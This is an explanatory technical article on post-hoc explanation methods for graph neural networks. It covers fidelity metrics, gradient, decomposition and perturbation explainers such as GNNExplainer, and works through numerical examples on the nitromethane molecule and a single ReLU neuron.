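# Post-hoc explanation methods for graph neural networks and how faithful they are to the model

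## Graph neural networks and what it means to explain one after training

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, as input. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and banks use them to look for fraud among payments. A trained GNN returns a prediction without a reason. A post-hoc explainer is a procedure applied to the network after training, without changing its weights, to find which nodes, edges or features a prediction depended on. The result is usually a highlighted piece of the graph. According to *ProtGNN* (2021), which introduced a GNN built to explain its own predictions, explanations produced separately from a model can be inaccurate or incomplete about its actual reasoning. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the same point about machine learning in general in 2018.

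### A molecule as a graph

Nitromethane is a molecule with one carbon atom, one nitrogen, two oxygens and three hydrogens. Leaving out the hydrogens gives a graph with four nodes and three edges, which connect the nitrogen to the carbon and to each oxygen. The nitrogen and oxygens form a nitro group (NO2), a structure that can make a molecule mutagenic, meaning liable to cause mutations.

A computer stores this graph as two tables. The adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where a bond joins two atoms and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix has one row describing each node. In the simplest scheme, carbon gets the row (1, 0, 0), nitrogen (0, 1, 0) and oxygen (0, 0, 1). Edges can have features too, such as whether a bond is single or double.

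The atoms have no natural order. Listing the nitrogen first rearranges the tables without changing the molecule, so a GNN has to give the same answer either way. Bahi (2026) points out in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that this rules out treating the adjacency matrix like an image and sliding filters across it.

### Message passing

Nearly all GNNs meet this requirement by message passing. Every node starts with its feature row as its vector. In each round, every node receives a message from each neighbour, merges the messages, and combines the result with its own vector:

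```
h(v, l+1) = UPDATE( h(v, l), AGGREGATE{ MESSAGE( h(u, l), h(v, l), e(u, v) ) : u a neighbour of v } )
```

Here h(v, l) is the vector of node v after l rounds, and e(u, v) holds the features of the edge between u and v, if it has any. Training adjusts the weights inside MESSAGE and UPDATE, which all nodes share. The output of AGGREGATE must not depend on the order of its inputs, so designers usually use a sum, a mean or a maximum. A mean discards the number of neighbours, and a maximum keeps only the largest value.

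The arithmetic is easy to follow on nitromethane without the learned weights. In this simplified version, each message is the neighbour's vector, AGGREGATE sums the messages, and UPDATE adds that sum to the node's own vector.

| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 4, 4) |
| Each oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |

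After one round, the carbon still has a zero in the oxygen place because no oxygen is bonded to it. After two rounds it has a 2 there, which came through the nitrogen. After L rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within L steps of it and on nothing further away. An explainer for a three-layer network can therefore rule out any effect on a node's vector from anything four steps away. It is much harder to determine what mattered within three steps. The carbon's final (2, 2, 2) does not show which path each amount took, and a real network also multiplies the vectors by learned matrices and applies a nonlinear function in every round.

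The well-known architectures differ mainly in how they combine messages. A graph convolutional network (GCN) takes an average with fixed weights that depend on how many neighbours each node has. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) uses a sum, which preserves the most information about the neighbourhood.

### Classifying a node and classifying a graph

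In node classification, the model turns a single node's final vector into probabilities over classes. For example, the data may be one large payment graph in which every account is a node, and the model predicts whether a given account is fraudulent. An explanation of that prediction is some part of the graph around the account.

In graph classification, the whole graph gets one label, so the network first has to collapse all its node vectors into one. A readout does this:

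```
h(G) = READOUT{ h(v, L) : v a node of G }
```

The readout must also ignore the order of the nodes. With a sum, nitromethane's two rounds give (6, 10, 12), and a final classifier turns such a vector into, say, a probability that the molecule is mutagenic. An early survey by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, describes MUTAG, the dataset most often used for this, which labels molecules by their mutagenic effect on a bacterium. Chemists know that carbon rings and nitro groups can produce this effect, so people expect a good explanation to highlight them.

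GNNs can also predict whether an edge exists between two nodes, or output a number instead of a class. Research on explainers has focused mostly on node and graph classification, as Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters*, although practitioners need the other tasks too.

### What an explainer receives and returns

A post-hoc explainer receives the trained network, an input graph and the network's prediction for that graph. It usually returns a score for every edge, node or feature. For nitromethane, the scores might be 0.9 for each nitrogen–oxygen bond and 0.2 for the carbon–nitrogen bond. The user then keeps the highest few, or everything above a threshold, and calls what remains the explanatory subgraph. In this example, the explanation is the nitro group if the user keeps two edges and the whole molecule if they keep all three. The user chooses this cutoff,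 and it is not derived from the network.

Explanations of this kind are instance-level, meaning each concerns one prediction. A model-level explanation describes what the network responds to in general, for example a small graph that gets a very high score for "mutagenic". Yuan and colleagues warn that such a graph may not correspond to anything in the real world. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction.

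Post-hoc methods all leave the network's weights fixed, but many of them read the weights or the gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one input number changes. Writers often use the term "black box" loosely when they say that these methods treat the network as one. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes post-hoc explanation as usually having black-box access to the model, but classifies two of its five families of methods as "white-box" because they need the model's internals.

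GNNExplainer, the pioneering method for graphs, is harder to classify. It gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, together called a mask, and tunes these numbers so that the masked graph still gets the original prediction. The tuning uses gradients, which are computed by working back through every layer's weights, so a person who could only submit graphs and receive predictions could not run the method as published. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless count it as black-box because, in their view, it needs only inputs and outputs.

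### The families of explainers

Kakkad and colleagues sort 24 post-hoc methods into five families. Gradient methods rank parts of the input by how sensitive the output is to them. Decomposition methods divide the output score, layer by layer, among all the parts of the input. Perturbation methods alter or remove parts of the graph and record how the output changes. Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour near one input, then explain the simpler model. Generative methods train or run a procedure that constructs a graph for which the network makes the same prediction.

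| Family, with examples | Needs from the trained network | Returns | Fitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (sensitivity analysis, Grad-CAM) | Gradients; for Grad-CAM also the last layer's node vectors | Scores for nodes, edges or features | No |
| Decomposition (LRP, GNN-LRP) | Weights and hidden values of the layers | Scores for nodes, or for walks along edges | No |
| Perturbation (GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX) | Outputs on altered graphs; gradients where the mask is learned | A mask or a subgraph | Often; some methods search instead |
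| Surrogate (GraphLIME, PGM-Explainer) | Inputs and outputs | Important features, or a simple model of how nodes affect the output | Yes |
| Generative (XGNN, GNNInterpreter) | Outputs on candidate graphs; gradients for some | A new graph typical of a class, or a subgraph of the input | Yes |

The "Fitted" column shows whether the explainer is itself optimised or trained, whether it is a mask, a surrogate model or a generator. This distinction matters for the dispute about trust. *ProtGNN* describes post-hoc explanation as the use of another explanatory model on a trained GNN, which describes surrogates well but gradients poorly. Yuan and colleagues think that methods that learn tend to capture the relation between inputs and predictions better, but are less trustworthy when the learning adds another black box.

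Authors disagree about which family some methods belong to. SubgraphX searches through progressively smaller pieces of a graph for the one that contributes most to the prediction. Yuan's and Kakkad's surveys list it under perturbation, while *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists it under generation. CAM scores nodes by combining their final vectors with the classifier's weights. Yuan's survey classifies it as a gradient or feature method, and Kakkad's as a decomposition method.

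*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) instead first divides methods by whether they came from explanation research on other kinds of model or were designed for graphs. It places GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer in one group and PGExplainer, a close relative of GNNExplainer, in another with the graph generators. These choices are mostly defensible, since SubgraphX both removes nodes and produces a graph. But a result about "generation-based explainers" in one paper may rest on a method that another paper classifies as perturbation-based, so it is safer to attach results to named methods.

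### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose an explainer highlights the nitro group in a molecule that the network has classified as mutagenic. A chemist would find this convincing, but it would be wrong about the network if the network had learned to rely on another atom that happened to be common among the mutagenic molecules in its training data. An accurate explanation of the network would then highlight that atom, even though it would seem wrong to the chemist.

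Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, while plausibility is how well it matches what people expect the reason to be. The two can differ because a network can reach correct labels in a way that has little to do with their true cause, so explaining the model is not the same as explaining the data. Yuan and colleagues ask for features that are important "for the model, not our humans". Nerini and colleagues likewise argue that an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour, since the model may have picked up patterns that differ from human-defined labels.

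Plausibility is still useful, but its scores need careful interpretation. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explainers, uses plausibility to evaluate the GNN itself, by comparing the decision process revealed by the explanations with human rationales. This works only if the explanations are faithful. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) measures plausibility as the match between an explanation and the expected ground truth, averaged for each combination of dataset, class, model and explainer. We can't tell from a low score alone whether the explainer misdescribed a good network or accurately described one that learned something else.

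### Sufficiency and necessity

Faithfulness has two parts, sufficiency and necessity. An explanatory subgraph is sufficient if keeping only that subgraph preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) connects sufficiency with factual reasoning and necessity with counterfactual reasoning, and requires a good explanation to meet both conditions.

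Suppose a network predicts "mutagenic" whenever a molecule contains at least one nitro group. In a molecule with two nitro groups, either one is sufficient for the prediction, but neither is necessary, because the other would still produce it. Only the two groups together are both sufficient and necessary. If the network instead requires a nitro group and a carbon ring, then in a molecule with one of each, the nitro group is necessary but not sufficient.

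In the first case, an explainer that looks for the smallest sufficient subgraph will return one nitro group and omit the other, so its explanation contains no mistake but is incomplete. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) distinguishes a minimal subgraph that is enough to determine the class from a faithful explanation, which covers all possible causes of the prediction. It defines the degree of faithfulness as the harmonic mean of a sufficiency score and a necessity score, so a high value on one cannot make up for a low value on the other. Scores of 1 and 0.1 give about 0.18, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary average.

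### Fid+ and Fid−

The most common measurements of these two properties are the fidelity scores. Write p(·) for the probability that the network assigns to the class it originally predicted, G for the input graph and S for its explanatory subgraph. Over N graphs, in the version Yuan and colleagues give for probabilities:

```
Fid+ = (1/N) × sum over graphs of [ p(G) − p(G without S) ]
Fid− = (1/N) × sum over graphs of [ p(G) − p(S alone) ]
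```

Fid+ measures necessity, and high values are good. Fid− measures sufficiency, and low values are good. Say the network gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic, 0.30 once the marked nitro group is gone, and 0.85 for the nitro group alone:

```
Fid+ = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60
Fid− = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05
```

This explanation scores well on both Fid+ and Fid−. In the molecule with two nitro groups, marking only one would put both scores near zero, which is good for Fid− but bad for Fid+. Fid− is negative when the probability is higher for the fragment than for the whole graph. Both scores may mislead, because a molecule with a piece cut out may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output on it may then mean little.

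A second version of each score uses accuracy instead of probability. It is less sensitive because it counts only whether the predicted class changes. If removal lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.55 in a two-class task, the probability version of Fid+ would be 0.35 and the accuracy version would be zero.

Papers also use other names for the same quantities, sometimes with the direction reversed. *BAGEL* and *Explaining the Explainers* use "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency", which correspond to Fid+ and Fid− respectively. In *Explaining the Explainers*, sufficiency is a difference in probability, so a smaller number means a more sufficient explanation. The degree of sufficiency in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* instead rises as the explanation becomes more sufficient.

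Fidelity scores also depend on how much of the graph the explanation covers. Marking the entire molecule gives a perfect Fid− of zero because nothing is left out, but it doesn't show which parts matter to the prediction. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explainers at equal sparsity, the fraction of the graph left out of the explanation. If an explanation marks two of nitromethane's three edges, its sparsity is one third.

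## Gradient and decomposition methods

Gradient and decomposition methods don't train a mask or a second model, so they aren't open to the objection that the explainer is another black box. Their scores can still mislead, because the formulas measure different things but produce highlighted graphs that look much the same.

A single neuron is enough to show the differences. Suppose a target node has two neighbours with one feature each, and the network computes:

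```
f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1)
```

ReLU is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The −1 is a bias, a constant that the network learned in training. When x1 = x2 = 1, the sum inside the brackets is 2, so the output is 2. An explainer has to estimate how much each neighbour mattered to that output.

### Saliency and guided backpropagation

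Saliency, also called sensitivity analysis, scores a node by its squared gradients:

```
S(v) = sum over features i of node v of ( ∂f/∂x(v,i) )²
```

In the example, the output rises at a rate of 1 as x1 increases and at a rate of 2 as x2 increases, so the squared scores are 1 and 4. They total 5, which has no relation to the output of 2. The scores describe how very small changes to this input would affect the output. Squaring also removes the sign, so a neighbour that lowers the output can get the same score as one that raises it. The method works on any differentiable network and needs one backward pass.

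Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, compared saliency with two other methods on an artificial infection problem. Each node was a person who was sick or healthy, and possibly immune. A sick person infected every neighbour who was not immune, unless the edge between them was "virtual". The network predicted everyone's state one step later. When a healthy person caught the disease from a neighbour, saliency gave a high score to the newly infected person's own node, because making that person sicker at the start would have raised the prediction. The score correctly described how the network responds to its input, but it did not explain where the infection came from.

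Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient travels backwards. At each ReLU, it passes a signal g back only if both the neuron's input z and the signal are positive:

```
signal passed back = max(0, g) if z > 0, otherwise 0
```

In the two-neighbour example nothing is negative, so the signals are the gradients, 1 and 2. In the infection problem, Baldassarre and Azizpour found that guided backpropagation ignored a person's immunity because its gradient was negative, even though immunity was the reason that person stayed healthy.

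The clipping can also remove positive effects. Suppose a hidden neuron computes ReLU(5 − x) and the output is ReLU(10 − hidden). At x = 1, raising x lowers the hidden value and raises the output, so the true gradient is +1. Guided backpropagation gives x a score of zero because it clips the negative signal that reaches the hidden neuron. Its scores are therefore unreliable even as measures of sensitivity.

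*Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) uses a third version, which computes the ordinary gradient and discards negative values only at the end, so x would keep its score of 1.

### Input times gradient

Multiplying each gradient by the input's actual value brings the score closer to a contribution:

```
score(i) = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i
```

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between an input's gradient and its contribution to the output with two investments. One returns $1.05 for every dollar invested and the other returns $10. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare these rates, which are the gradients. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the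 first contributed $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000.

In the neuron example, input times gradient gives the two neighbours scores of 1 and 2, for a total of 3. Near this input, the network computes exactly x1 + 2·x2 − 1, and the scores are the first two terms of that formula. Their total exceeds the output by 1 because neither score includes the bias of −1.

The multiplication also gives every zero-valued feature a score of zero, even if its absence was decisive. Baldassarre and Azizpour therefore encoded "healthy" and "sick" as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. Molecule graphs usually encode atom types as zeros and ones, so this method can never attribute a prediction to an atom not being nitrogen.

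Gradients can also miss an input's contribution where the network's function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it alone produced the output.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients to fix this. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the distance travelled:

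```
IG(i) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f( x′ + α(x − x′) )/∂x_i dα
```

With a baseline of (0, 0) in the neuron example, both inputs equal α at each point on the path, so the sum inside the ReLU is 3α − 1. This sum is negative until α reaches 1/3, so both gradients are zero up to that point. The gradients are 1 and 2 for the remaining two thirds of the path. The scores are therefore 2/3 and 4/3, which add up to 2.

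They always add up in this way. The property is known as completeness:

```
sum over i of IG(i) = f(x) − f(x′)
```

Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to approximately the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

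Neither completeness nor anything in the trained network determines which baseline to use. If the baseline is (0, 1) instead, where the output is already 1, x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0. These scores also satisfy completeness, since they add up to 2 − 1. Scores from the first baseline explain the change in output when both features are added, while scores from the second explain the change when only x1 is added.

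A black image is a fairly natural baseline for a photograph, but molecules have no obvious equivalent. For a network that predicted whether molecules were active against a biological target, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan set all atom and atom-pair features to zero, which does not describe any real molecule. In one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. Points along the path are also unrealistic, since halfway along it a carbon atom has the feature row (0.5, 0, 0), which did not occur in the training data.

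Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, use a "null graph" as the baseline, which keeps the input's nodes and edges but marks every type as "unspecified". To make the network neutral on null graphs, they added some with random labels to its training data. This makes the baseline more meaningful, but it isn't an option when the network to be explained is already trained. Because the null graph keeps the input's edges, the scores don't measure the effect of an edge's presence.

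The method has exposed a flaw in a GNN. In a second chemistry network, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. The scores looked chemically wrong, but they accurately reflected the network. Its architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contributed identically.

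### CAM and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) starts from the node vectors in the last layer. It requires a network that averages these vectors over all N nodes and passes the average straight to a linear classifier. If F(k, n) is the k-th number in node n's final vector and w(k, c) is the classifier's weight on it for class c, then:

```
class score  y(c) = sum over k of w(k, c) × (1/N) × sum over n of F(k, n)
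CAM(n, c)         = ReLU( sum over k of w(k, c) × F(k, n) )
```

This rearranges the network's own last step, except for the final ReLU, which sets the scores of nodes that count against the class to zero. Without that ReLU, and if the classifier has no bias, the average of the node scores equals the class score.

However, a node's final vector also contains information from other nodes. In the earlier nitromethane example, suppose the network sums the vectors instead of averaging them, and the classifier has weights (0, 0, 1), so it uses only the oxygen place of each final vector. CAM then gives 2 to the carbon, 4 to the nitrogen and 3 to each oxygen. The nitrogen ranks first, although the value in its oxygen place came entirely from the oxygens. Input times gradient, applied to the original atom features, gives 6 to each oxygen and zero to the other atoms. Both sets of scores add up to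 the output of 12, but they describe different layers. CAM assumes that final node vectors reflect the importance of the input nodes, which Yuan and colleagues call a heuristic assumption.

Grad-CAM removes the restriction on the architecture by replacing the classifier's weights with average gradients:

```
a(k, c)        = (1/N) × sum over n of ∂y(c)/∂F(k, n)
Grad-CAM(n, c) = ReLU( sum over k of a(k, c) × F(k, n) )
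```

Grad-CAM works at any message-passing layer and for networks with several layers between the readout and the output. On the last message-passing layer of a network that meets CAM's requirements, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same heat map, up to a constant factor. Pope and colleagues also use a version that averages the scores from all layers. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use the name Grad-CAM for a slightly different method, which multiplies each node's vector by that node's own gradient instead of the average gradient across nodes.

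Yuan and colleagues restrict both CAM and Grad-CAM to graph classification. In node classification, the final classifier usually takes only the target node's final vector as input, so decomposing that step would not show what the neighbours contributed.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a decomposition method, each neuron k passes its share of the output, called its relevance R(k), back to the neurons j that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

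```
R(j) = sum over k of [ z(j,k) / ( total(k) + ε·sign(total(k)) ) ] × R(k)

z(j,k)   = x_j × w(j,k)
total(k) = sum over j of z(j,k) + bias(k)
```

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The aim is conservation, meaning that relevance adds up to the same amount at every layer:

```
sum of R over the input = ... = sum of R over layer l = ... = f(x)
```

In the neuron example, the two neighbours contribute 1 and 2 and the bias contributes −1, so total(k) is 2. With ε at zero, LRP assigns them these same values as relevance. The values add up to the output only if the bias is counted, but the bias isn't part of the input graph. Baldassarre and Azizpour note that conservation does not fully hold in their networks for this reason. Other versions leave the bias out of the division, so the neighbours receive 1/3 and 2/3 of the output. These shares are 2/3 and 4/3, which happen to match integrated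 gradients with a zero baseline.

A gradient method and a decomposition method can be the same calculation. Ancona and colleagues prove that the version of LRP that includes the bias gives the same scores as input times gradient for any network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, as long as ε is negligible. LRP multiplies by a neuron's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, that ratio is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, the same as its gradient.

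The analyst also sets ε, a value that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls "kind of arbitrary". Baldassarre and Azizpour use 10⁻¹⁶, while *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses 0.1 to get smoother scores. If a neuron's total is 0.1, an ε of 0.1 halves the relevance it passes back.

Another version, the γ rule, strengthens positive weights by replacing each weight w with w + γ·max(0, w). If two inputs contribute +3 and −1 to an output of 2, their scores are 3 and −1 with γ = 0, and 2.4 and −0.4 with γ = 1. As γ grows, the scores approach 2 and 0. They add up to 2 for every γ, so conservation does not determine which γ is right.

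On the infection problem, LRP gave positive scores to the sick neighbour and to the edge not being virtual, and a negative score to the target's initial good health. Baldassarre and Azizpour found this more natural than the gradient explanations, which is a judgement about plausibility. When the network used a maximum to combine messages, all three methods identified only one of two sick neighbours, because a maximum passes gradient or relevance back to only one of its inputs.

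Sundararajan, Taly and Yan object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. Their example is:

```
f = ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )
g = ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )
```

At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, f and g both output 1. LRP with the bias left out of the denominator assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs of f, but 2 and −1 to those of g. Integrated gradients from zero assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both cases. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan consider the difference in LRP's attributions a defect, since two sets of weights can represent the same function and training may arrive at either. Their objection is decisive if an explanation should describe the function from inputs to outputs, but weaker if it should describe the steps of the computation, because f and g subtract the 1 at different points.

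### Excitation backpropagation

Excitation backpropagation divides a probability instead of the output. It assigns a probability of 1 to the chosen class and passes it backwards using only positive weights:

```
P(j) = sum over k of P(j | k) × P(k)
P(j | k) = x_j × w(j,k) / (sum of the same product over all positive weights into k)   if w(j,k) > 0
P(j | k) = 0   otherwise
```

For graphs, Pope and colleagues split each layer into two steps, averaging over neighbours and applying the weights, and pass the probability back through each. In the neuron example, this gives shares of 1/3 and 2/3. The shares always sum to 1, whether the network's output was 2 or 200, and evidence against the class never appears.

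### One neuron under each rule

| Method | x1 | x2 | Total | What the scores describe | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 1 | 4 | 5 | Sensitivity to tiny changes | Squaring or keeping the sign |
| Input × gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 | Terms of the linear formula that holds near this input | Zero as the reference |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | Shares of the change from the baseline | Baseline and path |
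| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shares of the change from the baseline | Baseline and path |
| LRP with the bias | 1 | 2 | 2, counting −1 for the bias | Shares of the output | Propagation rule, ε |
| LRP without the bias | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | Shares of the output | Propagation rule, ε |
| Excitation backpropagation | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Shares of the positive contributions | Ignoring negative weights |

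Every row is correct by its own definition. Scores that add up to the output are easier to read as shares, but that doesn't mean they predict the effect of removing a neighbour. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 1, setting x2 to zero lowers it by 2, and setting both to zero also lowers it by 2, since a ReLU cannot go below zero. No pair of scores can match all three changes, because the first two add up to 3, not 2. Input times gradient matches the first two, and integrated gradients from zero matches the third.

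Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this. The methods they study, which include input times gradient, integrated gradients and LRP, can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the network behaves linearly. One number per input cannot represent how inputs interact.

### GNN-LRP and walks

Interactions are especially important in GNNs because message passing multiplies the effects of edges together. In a two-layer network, an oxygen in nitromethane can influence the carbon's final vector only through the nitrogen–oxygen bond in the first round and the carbon–nitrogen bond in the second. Removing either edge eliminates this influence, so it should be attributed to the two edges jointly.

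*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which scores walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for the input and one for each layer, such as oxygen → nitrogen → carbon. It can also repeat a node from one layer to the next, since a node keeps its own information.

Nitromethane has 28 walks in a two-layer network. With the classifier that reads only the oxygen place, the 12 walks that start at an oxygen each contribute 1 to the output of 12, and the others contribute nothing. Grouping these 12 walks by their first node gives 6 for each oxygen, as input times gradient does. Grouping them by their last node gives 2 for the carbon, 4 for the nitrogen and 3 for each oxygen, as CAM does. Neither grouping shows that 8 of the 12 walks are at the nitrogen after the first round. Input times gradient gives the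 nitrogen zero, even though everything that passes between the oxygens and the rest of the molecule goes through the nitrogen.

That example has no nonlinear functions. For networks with ReLUs but no biases, Schnake and colleagues prove that the output still splits exactly into contributions from groups of edges, with one edge per layer. Multiplying every edge by s multiplies the output of a network with T layers by s to the power T, so only products of T edges contribute. GNN-LRP calculates the scores by applying LRP repeatedly along a walk. For a GCN, the step back from node K to its neighbour J is:

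```
R(j,K,L,...) = sum over neurons k in node K of
               [ λ(J,K) × h_j × w*(j,k) / (sum of the same product over all nodes J and neurons j) ] × R(k,L,...)

w* = w + γ·max(0, w)
```

Here j is a neuron in node J, h_j is its value, λ(J,K) is the strength of the edge, and R(k,L,...) is the relevance that has already been propagated back along the rest of the walk. The rule leaves out biases, and the analyst again chooses γ. Schnake and colleagues set γ to 2 and 1 in the two layers of one network and to 3 in a text classifier. GINs and other architectures need their own versions of the rule.

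The text classifier was a GCN that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with the grammatical links between words as edges. GNN-LRP assigned positive relevance to "the best movies" and negative relevance to "boring pictures". It also showed that the network used the name "Hugh Grant" as evidence for a positive review and "Sandra Bullock" as evidence for a negative one.

In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) studied a network that predicts mutagenicity and found that a nitro group together with the neighbouring carbon ring was a strong indicator. A method that scores atoms separately could not show this joint effect. They point out that the result agrees with chemical experiments, which supports the explanation's plausibility but doesn't show that it is faithful to the model.

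The main drawback of walks is their number. Even on nitromethane's small graph, the 28 walks become 76 with three layers and 568 with five. The original procedure needs a separate backward pass for each walk, although it can stop a walk early if its relevance becomes very small.

Users often want a score for a subgraph, which is the sum of the relevance scores of all walks that stay inside it. In the nitromethane example, the nitro group scores 10 out of 12, because two of the contributing walks end at the carbon, outside the group. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed how to calculate this sum in one backward pass. Many walks share their later steps, so the algorithm adds up the relevance within the subgraph at each layer before moving to the next, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of layers.

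Finding the most important individual walks is harder. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents a polynomial-time search, but it is exact only for paths through individual neurons. A walk between nodes combines many such paths, so a walk made of many weak paths can outrank one that contains the strongest single path. The search for node-level walks is therefore approximate, though Xiong and colleagues report that the error was negligible in their experiments.

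## Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods change the graph and rerun the network instead of reading scores from its internals. Most look for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction on its own, while counterfactual methods look for a small edit to the graph that changes the prediction.

Trying every subgraph is rarely practical. A molecule with 20 bonds, about the average in MUTAG, has 2²⁰ subsets of bonds, or roughly a million. Each method therefore needs a way to search the subgraphs. It also needs a way to remove the rest of the graph and a score for what remains.

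### The common loop

The survey by Yuan and colleagues describes a loop that these methods share:

1. Choose a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, node or feature.
2. Apply the mask to the input graph.
3. Run the trained network on the masked graph.
4. Compare the output with the original prediction, adjust the mask and repeat.

For an edge mask, step 2 usually means multiplying every message along an edge by that edge's number. The simplified two-layer network from the previous section, which uses only the oxygen place, outputs 12 for the whole nitromethane molecule. Masking out the carbon–nitrogen bond lowers the output to 10, and masking out one nitrogen–oxygen bond lowers it to 6. Masking out both nitrogen–oxygen bonds lowers it to 2, so removing the first lowers the output by 6 and removing the second lowers it by another 4. The loop measures such interactions directly, but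 only for the masks that the search tries.

### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, start from information theory. They look for the small subgraph S, together with its node features, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

```
mutual information = H(Y) − H(Y | S)
```

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one class has all the probability. The first term is constant because the network's weights are fixed. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, the entropy of the prediction when the network receives only the subgraph.

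Two changes make this computable. The first replaces the choice of a subgraph with a mask that gives each edge a fractional weight, which gradient descent can adjust. The loss is then computed on one averaged graph instead of being averaged over many random subgraphs. Ying and colleagues justify this with an inequality for convex functions. They acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, so they rely on their observation that the resulting explanations are good in practice.

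The second change replaces entropy with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the class being explained. Entropy is low whenever the network gives any class a high probability, even if it is not the class being explained. Suppose the network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.8 on one masked graph and 0.01 on another. The entropies are 0.50 and 0.06, so minimizing entropy favors the second graph, even though the network gives "not mutagenic" a probability of 0.99 there. The cross-entropies are 0.22 and 4.61, so minimizing cross-entropy favors the first.

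With two penalties added, the loss for an edge mask is:

```
loss(M) = −log p( y | A ⊙ σ(M), X )  +  a × sum of σ(M)  +  b × sum of ent(σ(M))

ent(m) = −m·log(m) − (1 − m)·log(1 − m)
```

Here y is the predicted class, A is the adjacency matrix, X is the feature matrix, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. M holds one adjustable number per edge, and the sigmoid function σ maps each to a value between 0 and 1.

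The size penalty, weighted by a, adds to the loss for every edge kept. Ying and colleagues set a to 0.005. Leaving the other penalty aside, an edge is then worth keeping only if removing it would lower a probability of 0.90 by more than about 0.0045. The entropy penalty, weighted by b, discourages mask values between 0 and 1. For each edge, it is 0.69 at a mask value of 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and zero at 0 or 1.

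The whole procedure for one prediction is:

1. Take the part of the graph that can affect the prediction. For a node in an L-layer network, this is everything within L steps.
2. Start with random mask numbers.
3. Run the network on the masked graph and compute the loss.
4. Work the gradient back through the network to the mask, and adjust the mask.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 100 to 300 rounds.
6. Drop the edges with low values and keep the connected piece that contains the target node, or the largest connected piece when explaining a whole graph.

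In step 6, the user must choose how many edges to keep. Ying and colleagues set this number to the size of the known correct explanation on artificial tasks and to 10 on real data. Two runs can also return different explanations because the start is random.

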